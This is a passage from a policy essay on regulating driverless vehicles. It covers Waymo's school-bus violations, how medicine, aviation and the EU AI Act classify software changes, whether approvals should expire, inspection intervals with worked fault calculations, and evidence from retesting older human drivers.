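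Human drivers also pass buses illegally. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But about 98 per cent of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo's fleet received many. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the fleet covers far more miles than any one driver, but all its cars share the same software, so a citation should lead to a correction in every one.

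Waymo could have reduced the risk while it looked for the remaining causes. The school district asked it to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, and NHTSA asked whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo believed its fixes were sufficient and refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It was more cautious in 2026, when its software could let cars drive into floodwater on faster roads. It restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a final fix (NHTSA, 2026). It seems better to narrow the operational design domain until a fix has passed its tests, especially when the fault endangers children.

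NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will also determine what caused them (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and violations are much less likely to lead to citations when the bus has no cameras.

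### How medicine, aviation and the AI Act sort changes

Regulators in other fields have also had to decide which changes need a new assessment. Under guidance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can agree changes with the agency in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will carry them out, test them and monitor the results. Changes that follow the plan need no further approval, but a change that creates a new intended use or a new kind of risk still needs it.

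The plan responds to a problem with updating medical AI. According to González and colleagues, only 2 per cent of the AI devices approved by the FDA had reported an update with new data. Approval was slow and expensive, so makers left old models in use even as their performance declined. Requiring a full driving exam after every update could likewise lead makers of self-driving vehicles to leave outdated software in use.

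In aviation, the approval a design change needs depends on its consequences. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or operation. A bigger modification, such as new wing tips, requires a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign of the flight-control software may require an entirely new certificate.

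As Ferrario and Hatherley describe the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. They think this approach could also be applied voluntarily to other AI systems, but they object that it is too coarse, because many permitted updates still change how far people should rely on a system's output. They would therefore set thresholds for telling users about a change. In a robotaxi service, those users would include the remote assistants, who need to know when the car starts requesting help in new situations.

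| Scheme | Main question about a change | Likely answer for the shorter left-turn gap |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Does it follow the agreed plan? | No new approval if the plan allows 4.5 seconds |
| Aviation | How much does it affect the whole aircraft? | Probably major, since it changes how the car operates |
| EU AI Act | Did the first assessment foresee it, and does it affect compliance or purpose? | No new assessment if the first one covered such retraining |

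The agreed plan would be the most useful of these for driving if it contained numbers. A plan that allowed gaps between 4 and 7 seconds would let the maker release the 4.5-second version without waiting. It would also stop the maker from reaching 3.4 seconds through a series of small updates, because the limit would not move with each update. González and colleagues want makers to decide in advance what to do if a new model is better for some patients and worse for others. A driving plan needs a similar rule for an update that improves left turns but makes the car worse at noticing cyclists at dusk.

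Aviation's category of minor changes would work poorly for self-driving cars, because retraining never alters a car's weight or balance but can nearly always alter how it operates. Aviation's requirement to assess the whole aircraft is more useful, because the fault in Waymo's software arose from two parts working together. Driving regulators could also adopt the AI Act's rule that a change of purpose requires a new assessment, even if the software stays the same. That rule would cover London and Danks's delivery truck when its owner sends it into the city.

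An agreed plan might not have stopped Waymo's August release, because a plan that allowed updates to improve predictions of other road users would have covered it. The plan should therefore also require the maker to run a fixed set of tests after every update, whatever the maker thinks has changed. These tests should include stopped school buses, with waits long enough to show whether the car starts moving again too early.

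## Should an approval expire, and what should be checked again?

A fixed set of tests after every update won't be run on a car whose maker has stopped updating it. The software may stay the same for years while the cameras age, the engineers who wrote it leave, and new kinds of vehicle appear on the streets. Human licences expire partly because drivers change. A driving system and its surroundings change in several ways, at different speeds, and not all of these changes need the same kind of check.

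### Cars, software, companies and tests

Individual cars deteriorate with use. A stone or a knock in a car park can crack a lens or leave a sensor pointing slightly the wrong way. If a forward sensor is one degree out, the car will place a pedestrian 60 metres ahead about a metre to one side of where she is, perhaps on the pavement when she is in the road. An inspector could check for this by placing targets at known positions and comparing those positions with the sensors' measurements. These faults develop in one car at a time, so someone has to check every car.

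Driving software doesn't wear out. Regulated systems also don't keep learning on the road, according to a document on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. An examiner would check the software by repeating the driving test, and would need to test only one copy because every car of the type runs the same version.

A company's safety processes can decline without any change to the cars. For example, the engineer who reads the incident reports may leave and not be replaced. To check for this, an auditor would pick some recent incidents and updates and trace what the company did about each one.

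The test itself also goes out of date. Neurohr and colleagues pointed out that a complete list of dangers does not stay complete as vehicles, rules and habits change. The European Commission wants regular reviews of the uses that its regulation on automated driving covers. Somebody would also have to compare the test scenarios with recent crashes and near misses, and add any that the test lacks.

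The standard behind the test can change too, because the Commission's regulation compares a system with human-driven vehicles. Suppose a system is 20 per cent safer than human-driven cars when it is approved, and human-driven cars then become 3 per cent safer every year. After a little over seven years, the unchanged system would be more dangerous than human-driven cars.

### Renewal dates now in force

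Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), requires the registered keeper, usually the operator, to check each car every day before it starts work. The check begins with a test drive and then covers the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, electronics and sensors. Every 90 days the keeper must also carry out an overall inspection, following the maker's manual. A main inspection is due six months after registration, compared with three years for an ordinary new car.

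These inspections depend heavily on the maker. The testing organisations carry out the main inspection using the maker's instructions, according to TÜV-Verband's *Entwurf eines Leitfadens für die §29 StVZO-Untersuchung für autonome Fahrzeuge nach AFGBV* (2024), a lobbying-register entry from the association of German inspection bodies. This reliance is hard to avoid with unfamiliar sensors, but if a maker overlooks a type of wear, its instructions will omit it.

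The keeper must also delete inspection reports after six months, which seems a mistake in a system built on repeated inspection. With an inspection every 90 days, the file never holds more than two or three reports, so an official could not use it to spot a camera that had drifted slowly over two years.

Germany's ordinance requires yearly training from the maker for staff who help the technical supervisor, the person who can switch off a car's driving system remotely or approve a manoeuvre. The training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. This test looks worthwhile, given that a Waymo car passed a school bus in January 2026 after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. But the ordinance sets no date on which the software has to drive for an examiner again.

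The European Union sets the minimum content and frequency of testing for ordinary cars, according to the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. The first inspection is due after four years and later ones every two years, while taxis need one every year. The Commission wanted yearly inspections for cars more than ten years old, according to a briefing from the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

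EU ministers rejected annual tests for older vehicles because of the extra cost to owners, according to The Connexion's *EU ministers reject plans for annual roadworthiness test for older vehicles*. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back cross-border roadworthiness car certificates* reports that a parliamentary committee did not consider the tests proportionate. In May 2026 the Parliament voted by 369 to 126 to open talks with the Council on a text that leaves them out, according to the European Parliament's *Periodic vehicle checks* (2026). Annual tests are therefore unlikely to become law. Anyone who wants approvals for driving systems to expire should likewise expect to be asked to show that the benefits justify the cost.

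Most company certificates must be renewed at least every three years, including the EU's safety management certificate and the UN's software update certificate. An authority may check the update procedures at any time between renewals, according to SecureWorld. In May 2026, Germany and Britain proposed also requiring makers of automated lane-keeping systems to show at least every three years that their safety management still complies (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026)). UN specialists have also been reviewing proposals on the continued validity of approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

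Testing permits also expire. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Term of Permit*, as it stood in March 2024, a testing permit lasted two years, and the company had to apply and pay a fee to renew it. Germany's testing permits normally last up to four years. The authority then extends them by two years at a time if the company still meets the conditions and nothing in the trial so far counts against an extension.

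| What is renewed | Rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The car | Germany, daily check | Every day of operation |
| The car | Germany, overall inspection | 90 days |
| The car | Germany, main inspection | Six months |
| The car | EU minimum for ordinary cars | Four years, then every two |
| The company's safety management | EU automated driving rules | At most three years |
| The company's update procedures | UN Regulation No. 156 | At most three years |
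| Permission to test | California (2024 text) | Two years |
| Permission to test | Germany | Up to four years, then two at a time |

None of these rules requires unchanged software to retake a driving test on a fixed date. The United States does not approve driving systems at the federal level, so there is no federal approval to expire.

### Thirty hidden faults

How often to inspect the cars depends partly on how long they would drive with undetected faults. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis develops 30 hidden sensor faults a year, at random times, and each affected car keeps driving until its next inspection finds the fault. With yearly inspections, a fault lasts six months on average, so the fleet accumulates 30 × 0.5 = 15 vehicle-years of driving with a fault each year. With inspections every 90 days, the average is 45 days and the total is 30 × 45/365, or about 3.7 vehicle-years.

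Both figures assume that every inspection finds the fault. If an inspection has only a chance *d* of finding it, and the interval between inspections is *T*, the fault lasts on average:

*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

The last column of the table assumes instead that the car itself detects 90 per cent of faults immediately and stops driving, and that a perfect inspection finds the rest.

| Interval | Inspection finds every fault | Inspection finds half | Self-diagnosis finds 90% first |
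|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 15 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Six months | 7.5 | 22 | 0.75 |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 11 | 0.37 |

*(Vehicle-years of faulty driving per year, in a fleet of 3,000.)*

An inspection every 90 days that misses half the faults allows more driving with undetected faults than a thorough one every six months. A regulator that considers only the interval may therefore end up with frequent, hurried inspections.

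In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom argues that the fixed 90-day inspection is disproportionate because driverless cars continuously monitor their own software and sensors and already undergo other inspections. It wants manufacturers to set inspection intervals in their manuals, and would let an automated self-test replace the daily test drive.

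The example partly supports Bitkom. If self-diagnosis finds more than about three-quarters of the faults, yearly inspections with it leave less faulty driving than 90-day inspections without it. Each extra inspection also prevents much less faulty driving when self-diagnosis works well. Moving from yearly to 90-day inspections adds about 9,200 inspections a year for this fleet. Without self-diagnosis, that is about 800 extra inspections for every vehicle-year of faulty driving avoided, compared with about 8,000 if self-diagnosis already finds 90 per cent of the faults.

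But the maker has to prove the 90 per cent figure. A computer can easily detect that a camera has stopped sending pictures, but it may not detect that a camera is one degree out, because the pictures still look normal. If the inspector only reads the car's own fault log, the inspection will miss the same faults as the self-diagnosis. In the example, three faults a year would stay in the fleet, and after five years 15 cars would have an undetected fault. Inspectors therefore need their own targets and instruments. A regulator could also introduce known faults into a few cars, count how many the self-diagnosis catches, and lengthen the interval if it catches enough of them.

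### Dates and triggers

An authority can also require a check after an event such as an update, a move to a new city, a pattern of crashes or the appearance of a new hazard. This puts the check at the time the risk changes, but somebody has to notice the event, report it and agree that it matters. A check scheduled for a fixed date happens even if everyone has missed the problem.

California now relies more on specific events to trigger checks. The rules it adopted in April 2026 allow heavy driverless trucks and tighten oversight of all classes of autonomous vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an apparent traffic violation they see, and the maker has 72 hours to respond, as Inside Global Tech explains. The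 state can also demand information about risky behaviour, and makers have to report more system failures. Each of these events gives the state a reason to ask for a new driving test, though none automatically leads to one.

The authority needs a threshold for deciding when a pattern of crashes or other dangerous events warrants an inquiry. Suppose a fleet normally runs one red light a month, and the authority opens an inquiry if it runs four or more in a month. Without any new fault, the fleet would reach that threshold by chance in about 2 per cent of months. If a new fault tripled the rate, the fleet would have a 35 per cent chance of reaching the threshold in any month, so the inquiry would begin after about three months on average. If the fault arose at a random time, the next yearly exam would be six months away on average, and it could still miss the fault.

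However, an authority that watched 50 kinds of event in this way would open about one needless inquiry a month because of false alarms. It should therefore respond to a trigger first with questions and targeted tests, and suspend the approval only if the answers are bad or the danger is serious.

Crashes are also a late signal, and some of the monitoring data that the UN rules require could reveal problems before anyone is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN drafting group with a study of such measures, based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means that comparing one crash with one stretch of normal driving on this measure would show the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time.

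That is impressive, but crashes are so rare that most individual alarms would still be false. The measure is more useful for spotting trends. If a fleet's cars follow other vehicles noticeably more closely in November than in June, an examiner has a reason to retest them before any have crashed.

In Germany, expanding to a new city already triggers a new check, because the keeper needs approval for each operating area. The authority can suspend that approval if the roads temporarily stop meeting the vehicle's requirements and the operator cannot show that the cars remain safe. Bitkom wants a simple notification or short procedure for adding neighbouring streets that the vehicle's approval already covers. This is reasonable if the streets are similar, but even the next street may have the first tramline or level crossing that the cars have met. It would make more sense to require a new check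 when the added area has a feature that the old one lacked.

A new hazard calls for a different response because it affects every maker. If a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular, the authority could write one scenario and ask all approved makers to run it in simulation within a month. It could do this without requiring a full exam or waiting for approvals to expire.

### The case for an expiry date

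An expiry date means that the manufacturer has to produce evidence to keep an approval, rather than an official having to find enough evidence to end it. This matters most for an authority with few engineers, because the approval ends if the authority does nothing.

Germany has shifted much of the burden of proof to makers without setting an expiry date. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must revoke a permission if a danger to life or limb cannot be ruled out, and it can suspend the permission while it investigates a well-founded suspicion. It can also inspect the maker at any time and demand access to software and algorithms. An authority with these powers gains less from an expiry date than NHTSA would, since NHTSA must make the case for a recall if a maker resists. However, officials can put off using powers that have no deadline.

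Expiry would also require systems that are already approved to pass new tests. New vehicle requirements usually apply first to new types and then to all new cars, while cars already on the road keep their approval. This makes sense for a door beam, which is expensive to replace, but much less sense for software that the maker can replace overnight. A system approved before examiners tested responses to school buses should have to pass that test to renew its approval.

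The argument for expiry is especially strong for provisional approvals. In March 2025, South Korea introduced a performance certification for Level 4 vehicles so that companies could buy them before the country had full safety standards for them. Once those standards exist, the original reason for accepting the certification in their place no longer applies.

An expiry date would also expose systems that their makers have abandoned. If a company goes bankrupt or loses interest in an old model, there may be nobody reading the monitoring data or preparing fixes. The authority would find out when nobody applied to renew the approval.

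### The case against

Unchanged software does not get worse at driving, so if the same version gets a different result on the same test, the cause is luck or a fault in the testing. A system that fails one run in 10,000 has about an 81 per cent chance of passing Mcity's full test, but only about a 34 per cent chance of passing it every year for five years (0.805⁵). About two in three such systems would lose their licence at least once in that time without having become any worse.

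Retesting unchanged software is therefore useful only if the test has changed or the examiner runs new cases. Monitoring may also find problems sooner. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared in traffic citations within weeks of the August 2025 release, long before an annual exam would have been due.

Renewals also take up the time of engineers and examiners who could be working on fixes. Bitkom makes a similar complaint about German law, which requires changes to a driverless vehicle to be approved before they are used. It warns that applying this to every software update would leave vehicles idle for long periods. It also argues that suspending a permission can do irreparable economic harm, and wants a warning first, a faster appeal and a legal time limit. A warning is reasonable when paperwork is late, but if cars are running red lights, it would let the danger continue.

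Suspending a fleet that is safer than human drivers can also lead to more injuries. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis that drive 3 million miles a week lose their approval for four weeks because of an administrative delay, and their passengers travel the same distance in human-driven cars. At the injury crash rates that Waymo publishes for its own cars and for human drivers (0.67 and 3.77 per million miles), the delay would lead to about 37 more injury crashes. The same delay would prevent crashes if the system were worse than human drivers, so the authority has to check the fleet's crash record before it lets an approval lapse.

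### What retesting older drivers achieved

Several countries make older people renew their licences more often or take extra tests, and researchers have studied the results.

*Elderly Licensure Laws and Motor Vehicle Fatalities* (Grabowski, Campbell and Morrisey, 2004) compared American states from 1990 to 2000. The death rate among drivers aged 85 and over was 17 per cent lower in states that required in-person licence renewal. Eye tests, road tests and shorter renewal periods had no clear additional effect.

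Two Nordic studies of screening older drivers found no benefit for drivers and possible harm to other road users. Hakamies-Blomqvist, Johansson and Lundberg (1996) compared Finland, which required medical checks from the age of 70, with Sweden, which did not. Older Finnish drivers did not crash less than Swedish ones, and more older pedestrians died in Finland. *Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits* (Siren and Meng, 2012) found no significant change in older drivers' fatal crashes after Denmark introduced a cognitive test, but deaths among older pedestrians and cyclists rose. Some people had probably stopped driving and started walking or cycling, which is more dangerous.

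Japan's results are more encouraging. Inada and colleagues (2023) studied a 2017 reform that sent drivers aged 75 and over to a doctor if a cognitive test suggested dementia. Crashes fell among men in that age group, though injuries to older pedestrians and cyclists increased.

These studies compare places or periods that differed in other ways, so none of them is conclusive even for human drivers. The analogy with software is also loose. Older drivers are retested because their sight and reactions decline, but unchanged software does not decline in this way. Many of the tests measured eyesight or memory instead of driving, so a good set of traffic scenarios might predict crashes better. A company that loses its approval may also have to take 3,000 cars off the road, compared with one when a person gives up driving.

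Two findings seem to carry over to self-driving vehicles. A strict-looking retest can fail to reduce crashes, so a regulator should check whether it works before making it frequent. How people travel after a driver or vehicle is taken off the road also matters, as the calculation for the grounded robotaxis suggests. In the American case, having to appear in person may have helped because some people who expected to fail never came. A renewal date might likewise remove systems that no company is prepared to defend.

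### When an old system fails a new test

The objections to expiry apply mainly to repeating an old exam every year. A longer period, perhaps three years to match the audits, would leave time for the test to change. The maker would then have to pass only the scenarios added since its last approval and a fixed set that checks for mistakes. It could run them in simulation months before the deadline, and if it applied on time, its old approval could continue while the authority considered the application.

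A system may fail a new test because its hardware is too old. If its cameras cannot detect a dark-clothed pedestrian well enough to pass at night, the authority could remove night driving from its operational design domain and let it continue by day. Sivak and Schoettle proposed this kind of restricted licence for new cars, and it could also apply to old ones.

Private owners are harder to protect. A British paper for the UN group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, describes "remote termination", which disables automated driving features until someone lifts the block. An owner could still drive a car that has a steering wheel, but she would have lost features she had paid for, through no fault of her own. The maker could owe her a refund if it chose not to renew the approval, which would also give it a reason to keep supporting old cars. If the maker no longer existed, someone else would have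 to pay, or the owner would bear the loss.
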